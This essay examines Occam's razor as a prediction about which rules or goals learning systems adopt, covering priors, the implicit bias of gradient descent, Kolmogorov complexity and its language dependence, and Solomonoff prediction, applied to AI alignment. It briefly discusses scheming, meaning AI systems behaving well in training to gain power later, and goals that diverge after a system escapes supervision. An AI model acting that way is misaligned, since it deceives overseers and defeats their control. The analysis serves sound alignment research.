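# Occam's razor as a predictor of what learning agents will believe, and its limits in arguments about AI alignment

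## Simplicity as a prediction about learners

Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference over more complicated ones. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Sober notes in *Ockham's Razor* (2026) that Ockham was not the first to hold such a view and that the name now covers a family of principles. Philosophers have mostly asked whether scientists ought to follow the razor. In machine learning, and in arguments about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), people also use it to predict that a learning system will tend to end up with the simplest of the rules or goals that fit what it has seen. Researchers can test this "predictive razor" without first settling whether simplicity is a good guide to the truth.

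### Data that leave the answer open

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains how machines learn from examples with the example of a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to tell good mangoes from bad by colour and softness. Softness runs from 0, rock hard, to 1, mushy. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the shopper has tried twenty mangoes. Those with a softness below 0.4 were bad, those between 0.5 and 0.8 were good, and none was softer than 0.8. One rule that fits all twenty is that a mango is good if its softness exceeds 0.45. Another is that a mango is good if its softness lies between 0.45 and 0.9. The two rules give opposite answers for a mango with a softness of 0.95.

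Each rule is a hypothesis, meaning a rule, model of the world or goal that an agent could adopt to account for its data. When several hypotheses fit equally well, philosophers say that the data underdetermine the choice. Buying more mangoes of the same sort does not help. Econometricians call this an identification problem, and Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that it does not shrink as the sample grows. Their example is survey non-response. In July 2025 about 67 percent of households answered the main US labour force survey, and interviewing more households at the same response rate reveals nothing about the third that did not answer. A different type of data, or an assumption, would help.

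The textbook section *Limitations* shows the extent of the problem by counting the labellings that fit a training set. Three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them all. A training set that covers six of the eight inputs leaves four labellings that fit it perfectly, and on each of the two remaining inputs, two of the four give "yes" and two give "no". With m features and n distinct examples, the number of perfect fits is 2 to the power (2ᵐ − n), which is enormous for any realistic m. If all those labellings were equally likely to be true, no method of prediction would beat any other on the unseen inputs, including random guessing, which is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem. Learning works in practice, so not all labellings can be equally likely, but a learner benefits from that only if it already favours some of them.

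This leaning is the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a similar definition in 1980, and Gordon and desJardins later widened it to cover any influence on which hypotheses a learner forms. "Bias" is a neutral term here. It can be a restriction, as with a learner that can only represent rules with a single cut-off, or a preference among rules that the learner can represent.

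### Prior odds, posterior odds and ten bits

Bayesian statistics expresses a learner's leaning towards some hypotheses over others as a prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. The posterior is the weight it gives each one afterwards. The essay *Inductive Bias* shows how much the prior can matter with an urn of ten balls, from which someone draws three red ones in a row without putting them back. A person who knew that the urn held five red and five white balls should lower the chance of red on the next draw from 1/2 before the first draw to 2/7 now. Someone who thought that each ball had been coloured independently, with an unknown fixed chance of red that could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, should raise it from 1/2 to 4/5.

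For two hypotheses A and B, the rule for updating is

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(data | A) / P(data | B)).

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses assigned to what happened. If both assigned it the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

In the mango example, suppose the learner's prior halves with every extra bit needed to write a hypothesis in some fixed language. (Which language to use, and whether bits are the right measure, are separate questions.) The rule with two cut-offs contains everything in the rule with one, plus an upper limit. If the shopper's scale distinguishes 1,024 degrees of softness, naming that limit takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The prior odds in favour of the single cut-off are therefore 1,024 to 1. The results for all twenty mangoes are equally probable under both rules,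 so the odds are the same after the tasting, and a thousand more mangoes of middling softness would not change them. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the same update one observation at a time, with each hypothesis's weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the latest outcome and all the weights then rescaled. The two rules' weights are multiplied by the same amount for each of these mangoes, so the ratio between them stays constant.

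Observing mushy mangoes would quickly change the odds. Suppose each rule allows a 1 percent chance that any given mango doesn't match the label the rule gives it. A mango of softness 0.95 that turns out bad is then 99 times as probable under the two-cut-off rule as under the single cut-off, so the odds for the single cut-off drop to about 10 to 1. A second bad one shifts the odds to nearly 10 to 1 in favor of the two-cut-off rule. A little evidence that distinguishes the rules can therefore outweigh even a strong prior, and the prior decides between them only when such evidence is missing.

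A learner can favor the single cut-off over one particular rival by 1,024 to 1 and still be only modestly confident in it, because other rivals also fit the data. About 205 of the 1,024 possible upper limits lie above 0.8, where the shopper has no data, and each gives a rule that fits. Together these rules have a fifth of the weight of the single cut-off, so the odds that there is no upper limit are only 5 to 1. A learner that averaged over the single cut-off and all these rules would put the chance that the 0.95 mango is bad at roughly one in eight.

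The halving was also a stipulation. On what Sterkenburg calls the Bayesian establishment view, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and proper updating but does not constrain the prior. We have to study a given learner to find out whether its prior falls off with length, and how steeply.

### A bias that nobody wrote down

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually train it by gradient descent, starting from small random weights and repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that reduces the error on the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that such a system does not learn from the data alone. A network with more weights than data points has infinitely many settings that fit the training set exactly but give different outputs on other inputs. Which of these settings training finds must therefore also depend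 on the architecture, the optimizer, the scale of the initial weights, and the point at which training stops. These all act as priors, although nobody states them explicitly as a Bayesian would.

A model with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows how this happens. It is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2, so every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly. The code contains no explicit preference among these pairs. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. Because the two inputs are equal, every step changes both weights by the same amount, and training ends at (1, 1). Given the new input (1, 0), this model outputs 1. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit the training example just as well, but they would output 2 and 0 respectively.

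The toy case is an instance of a general result. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Zhang and co-authors showed in 2017 that in linear regression with at least as many features as data points, gradient descent finds the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. The way an engineer presents the inputs also affects the result. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the example of fitting a curve with a standard family of polynomials. As usually defined, the higher-degree polynomials need larger coefficients to contribute as much, and gradient descent favors small coefficients, so the optimizer and the choice of polynomials together produce a bias towards low-degree curves.

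Some biases are deliberate. Engineers add penalties on large weights, or build image networks to recognize a cat wherever it sits in the picture. The rest are harder to see, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tries to measure them by estimating which explicit penalty would have the same effect. A network's "prior" is therefore shorthand for how training distributes its results over the hypotheses that fit the data, and the network need not do Bayesian arithmetic to have one. On one natural reading, odds of 1,024 to 1 between two hypotheses would mean that training runs from different random starts end at the first about a thousand times as often as at the second.

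None of this yet establishes a bias towards *simplicity*. The weights (1, 1) have the smallest sum of squares, but a person might well call (2, 0) simpler because it uses only one input.

### Advice, the world and the learner

Writers use the name "Occam's razor" for at least three claims, and one can be true without the others. The first is that an inquirer ought to prefer simple hypotheses. The second is that the truth tends to be simple. The third, the predictive razor, is about what a given learner will in fact do.

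The advice can be good even when the world is not simple. Suppose the true boundary between good and bad mangoes, plotted by colour and softness, is a wiggly curve, and the shopper has tried six. A curve flexible enough to match any six mangoes will mostly reflect the quirks of those six, and a straight line may well predict better, though it is false. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a razor of this kind without assuming that the truth is simple. A learner that gives up some fit for simplicity gains guarantees about how far its error on new cases can exceed its error on the sample. But Sterkenburg's 2023 paper of the same title explains that this simplicity is a property of a whole class of hypotheses, roughly its inability to fit arbitrary data. A small class of very complicated rules would get the same guarantee. So this defence of the razor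 as advice, taken alone, gives no reason to pick the one-cut-off rule over its rival.

The claim about the world is that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry quotes Newton's remark that "Nature is pleased with simplicity", and Galileo expressed a similar view. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the claim. Even where a simple hypothesis is true, the predictive razor can fail because a learner may not find that hypothesis. Suppose a single cut-off separates the good mangoes from the bad at one market stall. Sterkenburg discusses an algorithm that memorizes its training examples and answers "0" to everything else. At this stall, it would recall every mango it had tried and reject all the others, including good ones. Its hypothesis would be a list of exceptions that gets longer with each new good mango it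 tries.

The reverse case is more common. A learner that settles on the single cut-off confirms the predictive razor but buys bad fruit, because very soft mangoes are often rotten. A sensible adviser would not recommend the single cut-off, since a shopper who knows that fruit rots has good reason to include the upper limit, even though it adds ten bits.

Only the predictive razor is a claim about agents, and those agents need not be machines. Sober distinguishes the usual normative question from the descriptive question of whether humans and other organisms use something like the razor in perception, memory and thought. For example, people watching a film see lasting objects that move, although the film is a series of still pictures. One conjecture is that a preference for simplicity helps cause this. That could be true of human vision even if preferring simplicity had no merit as a philosophy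 of science.

Confusing the claims leads to mistakes when people reason from the success of neural networks. A popular explanation of why networks predict well on new data is that training favours simple functions among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete, because a preference for simple functions helps only if simple functions happen to suit the data, and they know of no theorem that guarantees this for individual functions. Inferring a simplicity bias from good predictions leaves the same gap. Good test scores are evidence that a network's bias suited the test data, but they do not show that the bias was towards simplicity on any measure fixed in advance.

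### Goals that fit the same training

In alignment, the competing hypotheses are often goals. Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot to return to its charging dock, and the dock stands against the north wall throughout training. A robot that aims to reach the dock and one that aims to reach the north wall would behave identically and earn identical scores. (So would one that aims at the score itself, but that possibility involves a separate argument.) If someone then moves the dock to the south wall, the robot that aims for the north wall will still travel there as competently as before, but it won't be able to recharge.

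As with the mangoes, each further day of good behaviour in the original building is equally probable under both goals, so it doesn't change the odds between them. The engineers could move the dock during training, which would provide the different type of data that Dominitz and Manski ask for. That works when the engineers have thought of the relevant difference and can stage it. Alignment researchers worry mostly about cases where they can't, such as when two goals would lead to different conduct only after a system had escaped the supervision under which it was trained. Predicting what such a system will do requires a claim about its inductive bias. A common choice is the predictive razor, the claim that training will tend to produce whichever goal is simplest.

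The claim that the world is simple is no longer reassuring here. With mangoes, a learner that always chose the simplest rule would at least be right wherever the truth was simple. But what the engineers wanted from the robot is a fact about the engineers, and "go north" can still be shorter than what they had in mind, however simple the laws of nature are.

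## What counts as simple

Someone who predicts that a learner will favour simple hypotheses could be measuring simplicity by the length of a program, the time it takes to run, the size of a network's weights, or the share of weight settings that produce the same behaviour. These measures can rank the same two hypotheses in opposite orders, so the prediction is not definite until its author picks one. Counting the words in an English description is another measure, but a robot does not store its goal in English, so "go north" may not be simpler for it than "return to the charging dock".

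### The length of the shortest program

The best-known measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, present it as a way round an old paradox. The phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" has ten words, so it seems to define an integer that by its own account it can't define. The ordinary notion of a description is too loose to support a theory, and the three mathematicians replaced descriptions with programs. For an object x and a machine U that runs programs,

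K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A string of ten thousand 1s has a low complexity, because a short loop prints it and the number 10,000 takes only 14 bits to write. A record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to 10,000 bits, since a program can do little better than contain the whole record. The measure applies to anything that people can encode as a string of bits, including a decision rule, a model of the world or a goal.

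No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. It would need only the code for computing K, a loop, and the 20 bits it takes to write "a million". If this program were a few thousand bits long, it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. (If the code for computing K were itself longer than a million bits, a larger number would produce the same contradiction.) *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) traces the difficulty to the halting problem. We could look for the shortest program for x by trying all the short ones, but some run forever, and no general method identifies which. A program that prints x sets an upper limit on x's complexity, but a shorter one may still be running.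 Researchers who want actual numbers therefore use file compressors, which also give only upper limits.

The universal prior uses these lengths to give each computable hypothesis h a weight of about 2^(−K(h)). Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, credits this choice to Solomonoff, who used it in a general theory of prediction and proved a limit on the errors such a predictor makes. Each extra bit halves the weight, as if programs were written by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular 12-bit program would then come up with probability 2^(−12), and a particular 13-bit program half as often. (The language must not let one complete program be the beginning of another, or the probabilities could add up to more than 1.) The mango shopper's prior, which also halved with every extra bit, was a small-scale version of this.

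Data seldom fit a rule exactly, and two-part minimum description length, a method associated with the statistician Jorma Rissanen, allows for misfit. It scores a hypothesis H on data D by the sum

L(H) + L(D | H),

the bits needed to write the hypothesis plus the bits needed to write the data with its help. Suppose the shopper has now tried 200 mangoes and wants to send the results to a friend who already knows how soft each one was. Each cut-off costs 10 bits. If a single cut-off gets three mangoes wrong, the shopper must also say which three, and there are 1,313,400 ways to choose three from 200, so that takes about 20 bits and brings the total to 30. A rule with two cut-offs and no exceptions costs 20 bits and wins. If the single cut-off gets only one mango wrong, naming the exception takes about 8 bits, and the single cut-off wins with 18. Because the user picks the code, the score is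 computable, though another code could change it. When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the second term is the same for both and only L(H) separates them.

### Charging for computation

A short program can take a very long time to run. *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice* (Bricman, 2022) gives the example of a loop that simulates every possible physics in turn, which is extremely easy to describe but infeasible to run. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, whereas a speed prior gives a program less weight the longer it runs.

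Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity is one way to weigh a program's length against its running time. As Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff describe it, the measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time raises the score by as much as adding one bit of code. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁶⁰ steps scores 160, and a 140-bit program that finishes in 2¹⁰ steps scores 150, so the longer program counts as simpler. This kind of penalty seems more realistic for a learner with limited computation, although a real learner may not treat a doubling of running time as equivalent to one bit of code.

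Circuit size measures computation differently, as the number of elementary operations, or gates, in the smallest circuit that computes a function on inputs of a fixed length. For example, a program can check whether a string of a thousand bits contains an odd number of 1s using a loop of a line or two, and the same loop works for a million bits. A circuit has no loops, so if each gate can compare two bits, it needs 999 gates for a thousand bits and 999,999 for a million. A function that repeats one small step many times can therefore have a short program but a large circuit. Garrett Baker pointed out in a comment on Bricman's catalogue that it had left out the prior based on circuit complexity. The omission matters for neural networks because a single pass through a standard network resembles a circuit more than a program with loops.

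### Programs, parameters and weights

A neural network stores its hypothesis in its weights, so researchers have no written program whose length they can measure. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems will behave well in training as a means to gaining power later, distinguishes two notions of simplicity that writers on this subject often conflate. The first, "re-writing simplicity", is measured by the length of the code needed to write the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses this notion. It assumes that the network implements something more abstract than its list of weights, since otherwise the code would just copy out the weights.

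"Parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers this notion because it doesn't require choosing a programming language and concerns a resource that training has to allocate, but he concedes that how to measure it is a further question. Parameter simplicity can differ greatly from program length. For example, a Python loop that checks whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s stays the same size as the input grows, but a network without loops needs connections to every bit.

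Weight norm is easier to calculate. The usual versions add up either the squares of the weights or their absolute values, and Bricman notes that engineers use penalties on both extensively. The model with two weights that Section 1 trained on one example shows how much the version matters. Its solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0) fit equally well:

| | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 2 | 4 | (1, 1) |
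| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 2 | neither |
| Number of non-zero weights | 2 | 1 | (2, 0) |

A norm also describes a particular setting of the weights, not the function they compute. Many networks contain units that pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones. If an engineer multiplies the weight leading into such a unit by 10 and divides the weight leading out of it by 10, the network still computes the same function. But if both weights start at 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01. To compare two functions by norm, a researcher therefore has to find the smallest norm with which the network can compute each one.

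### Two languages, two verdicts

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine U, which amounts to a choice of programming language. The invariance theorem limits that dependence. For any two universal languages U and V, meaning here languages that can each run the other's programs after a fixed preamble, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The proof uses interpreters. Suppose someone writes a 100,000-bit interpreter for Lisp in Python, the two languages that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses as its example. Any Lisp program placed after the interpreter becomes a Python program with the same output, so the shortest Python program for a string is at most 100,000 bits longer than the shortest Lisp program for it. An interpreter for Python written in Lisp gives a limit in the other direction, and c is the larger of the two limits. Since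 c doesn't depend on x, it matters less for longer strings. A difference of 100,000 bits is only 0.01 percent of the length of a billion-bit file, and the *Lecture Notes* treat the constant as irrelevant for long enough strings.

Comparing two hypotheses is a different matter, because the prior odds depend on the *difference* between their lengths, however long each of them is. Suppose that hypotheses A and B fit the data equally well and have these lengths in two languages:

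| | A | B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 12 bits | 18 bits | 2⁶ = 64 to 1 for A |
| Second language | 20 bits | 15 bits | 2⁵ = 32 to 1 for B |

A is 8 bits longer in the second language and B is 3 bits shorter. The invariance theorem allows both changes with a constant of only 8 bits, far below the size of any practical interpreter, yet together they shift the odds by a factor of 2,048 and reverse which of the two is favoured. In general, each length can change by up to c, and the two can change in opposite directions, so the order is guaranteed to be the same in both languages only if the gap in one of them is more than 2c. With the 100,000-bit interpreters, the gap would have to exceed 200,000 bits.

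A common reply is that evidence eventually outweighs the choice of language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) reports a version of this reply, that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. But data that are equally probable under A and B, like the mangoes of middling softness, don't change the odds between them. A learner who starts with the first language stays at 64 to 1 for A, and one who starts with the second stays at 32 to 1 for B.

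For any two strings, someone can build a universal language that reverses which one is simpler. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2008) describes how to make a string simple when its shortest program in an ordinary language is long. A new language works in the same way as the ordinary one, except that one very short input runs that long program. The string is now simple because the long program is built into the interpreter, which the measure doesn't count. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a study of complexity in short sequences, likewise notes that for any given sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity.

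### Would reasonable languages agree?

Kolmogorov knew about the constant. In remarks that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, he doubted that anyone could choose one machine without some arbitrariness, but he expected the complexities given by "reasonable" choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. That difference is small for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but it is very large when comparing two hypotheses, since a shift of 200 bits multiplies the odds between them by about 10⁶⁰.

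No one has found a principled way to pick the language. Hutter, who thinks algorithmic complexity is the right way to make Ockham's razor precise, writes that the choice of machine "seriously hinders applications to 'small' problems" and calls the search for a unique best machine the most important open problem in the study of algorithmic randomness. Carlsmith uses the term "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is still objective and that the various measures all track it imperfectly. He sees some merit in this view, since different measures often give similar results, but declines to assume it.

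Delahaye and Zenil tested a modest version of the idea on two standard models of computation. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and a cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once according to their neighbours. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines of a very small type and all 256 of the simplest automata, and counted how often each short string of 0s and 1s appeared in the output. Strings with short programs should turn up more often, so they used frequency as a stand-in for complexity. Among three-bit outputs of the Turing machines, 000 and 111 each made up about 44 percent, and 001 made up 0.3 percent.

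They then grouped strings that are mirror images or have their 0s and 1s swapped, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 1 for strings of two and three bits, fell to 0.44 at six bits, and rose to 0.80 at twelve. Two unrelated and fairly natural models therefore agree much more than chance would explain, but still rank some pairs in opposite orders. The strings are tiny, though, and computer scientists had already singled out both models as elegant. Nobody has shown that the languages implicit in trained networks would agree this closely.

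A commenter on the forum LessWrong, dxu, gives a more ambitious reply, accepting that the constant has no limit in principle but arguing that a learner's physical implementation limits it in practice. Some encoding schemes are too big for any physical system to implement, and dxu expects virtually all the others to agree about the description lengths of "natural" and "unnatural" goals.

This is convincing in extreme cases. Suppose an unnatural goal consists of a separate instruction for every atom in the universe at every moment, with no pattern to the list. A language in which that goal is short must have the list built in, and no machine could hold it. But most disputes are about much smaller differences. A one-megabyte interpreter, or eight million bits, is easy to build and has room to give a one-word name to a goal that takes millions of bits to write in Python. The warehouse robot's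 two possible goals, reaching the dock and reaching the north wall, are both natural by any ordinary standard, and their descriptions may differ in length by only a few bits.

A defender of the reply would need more than physical possibility to settle a comparison like that one. They would need to show that switching between realisable languages changes description lengths by less than the gap between the two goals. They would also need a way to recognise a natural goal without already relying on a favoured language, and some reason to think that the learner's bias follows description length in any of these languages.

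### What the agent already represents

A hypothesis can be expensive for a learner that starts from nothing and cheap for one that already has its parts. Conditional complexity captures the difference. For a machine B that takes a program p and an extra input y, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff define it as

K_B(x | y) = min { |p| : B(p, y) = x },

the length of the shortest program that outputs x when y is available for free. If y is the text of *War and Peace* and x is the same text with every "Pierre" changed to "Peter", K(x) is enormous and K(x | y) is a few dozen bits.

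The mango shopper's upper limit took 10 bits to specify. A shopper who already knows at what softness fruit begins to rot can write "until it rots" instead. If picking out that knowledge takes 2 bits, the prior odds for the single cut-off fall from 1,024:1 to 4:1, even though the shopper hasn't tasted another mango.

Carlsmith, following Hubinger and co-authors, argues that the simplicity of an advanced system's goal depends on how much complexity it adds once the system has a good model of the world. A system that understands honesty well enough to predict honest people already represents the concept. To pursue honesty, it may need only what Hubinger calls a pointer, which marks an existing concept as the thing to aim for. Carlsmith gives the example of pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take far more parameters to represent than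 pleasure, but it isn't obvious that a system that already represents both would need more parameters to pursue it.

The pointers could also differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a network that keeps its concepts in a numbered database, with pleasure at position 15 and *wabi-sabi* at position 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits and the second takes 17. This makes pleasure the simpler goal, but the example assumes that simple concepts get the low numbers, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone should rely on such a toy model.

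Carlsmith also gives a rough upper limit on the number of parameters needed to point to a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, then 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a goal of average complexity takes at most 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. By this measure, the differences between goals are very small. Under the universal prior, however, a difference of 50 bits means odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, because the prior assumes that a learner's preference halves with each extra bit. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training selects models this way.

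What counts as simple also depends on when a network learns its goal. A pointer to a concept is simple only if the network already has that concept. If a network acquires a goal early in training, before it has formed a concept of its designers' intentions, the goal can't point to those intentions, and the network may instead learn a cruder goal built from the concepts it has. The warehouse robot might need a sense of direction before it can tell a charging dock from any other metal box.

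### Simplicity by definition

People sometimes call a hypothesis simple because it was more probable to begin with. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and illustrates it with a murder in a town of a thousand equally likely suspects. "The murderer is a man" has a prior probability of about one half, so it takes about one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" has a much lower prior probability, so it takes more evidence. In this sense, the simpler hypothesis is more probable by definition.

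If "simplest" means "what the learner was most inclined to adopt", then "the robot will adopt the simplest goal that fits its training" means only that it will adopt the fitting goal it was most inclined to adopt. Whether the robot later heads for the north wall or the dock, a defender of the razor can conclude that its goal was the simplest. Since no behaviour would count against the claim, it doesn't help predict what the robot will do. The razor makes a prediction only if someone fixes the measure of simplicity without looking at what the learner prefers.

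A related confusion is to treat the hypotheses in a large set as if each were simple. In the mango example, the roughly 205 fitting rules with an upper limit together had a fifth of the single cut-off's weight. Two thousand such rules would together have outweighed the cut-off, although each would still have been more complicated than it. Carlsmith makes a comparison with a box of gas. The condition "the molecules are spread roughly evenly" is easy to satisfy because so many arrangements satisfy it, even though any one of them may be hard to describe.

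The last measure, the volume of parameter space, comes close to trivial simplicity. A function's volume is the share of weight settings that make a network compute it, when the settings come from the random distribution that engineers use to start training. For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and "no" otherwise. On the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), its answers depend on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. If both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, a quarter of settings give three yeses and a quarter give three noes. Four mixed patterns, such as yes-no-yes, get an eighth each. The other two, yes-yes-no and no-no-yes, are impossible. Volume applies to functions, and it depends on the network's design and starting distribution rather than on a programming language.

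If "simple" just means "large in volume", it is trivially true that randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions. It is not trivial that *training* ends at functions of large volume, since gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random, and experiments can test that. Nor is it trivial that functions of large volume are simple on some other measure. A theorem known as the Levin bound seems to provide the link. Carlsmith summarises it as

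P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1)),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on f. A function with a long shortest program can therefore have only a small volume.

Carlsmith suspects that this theorem is less informative than it looks. Anyone who knows the distribution can give the high-volume functions short codes, much as Morse code gives common letters short signals, so a bound of this kind would hold for any distribution over weights. The preference for short descriptions would then come from the coding rather than from anything particular to neural networks. Carlsmith adds that he doesn't yet understand why Mingard, who has studied the question experimentally, regards the theorem as non-trivial. He finds the experiments more substantive. They score functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how well a string compresses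 by looking for repeated patterns, and the score doesn't depend on which network produced the string.

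## The theoretical case for expecting a simplicity bias

Someone who has chosen a measure of simplicity, such as program length in an ordinary programming language, still needs a reason to expect learners to favour hypotheses that score well on it. Theorists have offered four reasons. One uses only the fact that probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The others appeal to the success of an idealised predictor, the orderliness of the world, and how few examples it takes to test a short hypothesis.

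### Probabilities that must fade

Suppose a learner considers infinitely many hypotheses, each written as a program, and gives each some positive weight. The weights can't total more than 1, so at most a million hypotheses can have a weight of a millionth or more. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so the hypotheses get arbitrarily long, and beyond some length they all weigh less than a millionth. The same reasoning works for any other threshold. However the learner assigns its weights, then, they must shrink towards zero as the hypotheses get longer, and they can't all be equal. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) notes that with a finite set, someone with no relevant knowledge can give each hypothesis the same weight.

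This argument requires the weights to shrink only eventually. Among hypotheses of up to a million bits, a learner could give longer ones more weight than shorter ones, and let the weights shrink after that. The warehouse robot's two candidate goals, reaching the dock and reaching the north wall, presumably both fit within a million bits, so the argument doesn't settle which of them gets more weight. The shrinking also isn't specific to simplicity, because the weights must approach zero however we order the list of hypotheses. And an actual neural network has a finite number of parameters, each stored to finite precision, so it can compute only finitely many functions and could in principle give them all equal weight.

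A defender can reply that even a finite set limits the weight of a *typical* long hypothesis, but this limit doesn't give short hypotheses an advantage. There are 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits, and their weights add up to at most 1, so their average weight is at most about a millionth. A learner can satisfy this limit without preferring short strings by giving equal weight to all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 bits.

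*Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly 2005) examines a subtler argument that tries to derive a preference for simplicity from fairness. In the mango example, a fair-minded shopper might give half the weight to "there is no upper limit" and half to "there is one", spread evenly over the 1,024 possible limits. The single cut-off, which has no upper limit, then outweighs each rival by 1,024 to 1. Ten extra bits gave the same odds earlier, but this argument doesn't rely on description length. Kelly objects that being fair to the two theories means being unfair to the individual rules. A shopper could just as fairly give each of the 1,025 rules the same weight, and the single cut-off would then have no advantage over any one rival.

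### A predictor with a limit on its errors

Solomonoff's theory of prediction offers something more substantial. Bits arrive one at a time from a source μ, which may be random, like a biased coin, provided that a program can compute its probabilities. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out how the predictor works. It considers every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit, as in the universal prior, and sees how much of the total weight belongs to programs that continue with a 1. If M is the predictor's probability for a 1, the theorem is

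Σ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

The sum runs over all time steps, E is the average over the sequences the source might produce, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total expected squared error is at most about 347, even over an endless sequence. An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times on average. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. For a source with no randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit of K ln 2 on the total probability the predictor assigns to wrong bits, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit source.

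The proof rests on what Hutter calls dominance. A predictor that averages over hypotheses gives any data at least the probability that the true source gives them, multiplied by the weight of the true source. If that weight is 2^(−K), the predictor's probability for the whole sequence is at most 2^K times too small. The natural logarithm of that factor, K ln 2, limits the total contribution from all the errors. For bits, each error contributes at least twice its square, which gives the ln 2 / 2 in the bound.

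Weighting hypotheses by brevity provably leads to good predictions, but so do other weightings. So even if the sources of our data are computable and capable agents predict those data well, it doesn't follow that those agents will weight hypotheses by brevity. Hutter's version of the theorem covers any prior that gives the true source some positive weight w, with ln(1/w) in place of K ln 2. If a prior gives a true source of 1,000 bits a weight of one half, the limit drops from 347 to about 0.35. A predictor needs a prior that gives the true source enough weight, and favoring brevity helps with that only when the true source has a short description.

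Kelly makes a similar point about theorems which show that a learner with a simplicity bias eventually reaches the truth. A learner with almost any other bias would eventually reach it too, so the theorems show only that a simplicity bias does no permanent harm. Kelly defends the razor because it minimises changes of mind on the way to the truth. A shopper who assumes there is no upper limit on how soft a good mango can be, until a mushy one turns out bad, needs to reverse that assumption only once. A shopper who starts by assuming a limit may have to abandon it after many good soft mangoes and then return to it when a still softer one is rotten. This is a reason to follow the razor, but it doesn't imply that any particular learner will.

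### Languages that make an agent dogmatic

Solomonoff's limit depends on the language in which we measure K. A change of language that adds 100,000 bits to the description of a 1,000-bit source raises the limit from 347 to about 35,000. That is still finite, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, accept that prediction works in this sense for any choice of language. Kelly adds that the coding of the data matters. If an instrument records green emeralds as 0 and blue ones as 1, "always green" is a constant string of 0s. Another instrument could record 1 for green before time t and for blue afterwards, and 0 for the reverse. A constant string of 1s then means that emeralds change from green to blue at t, and the same prior favours expecting blue emeralds after t.

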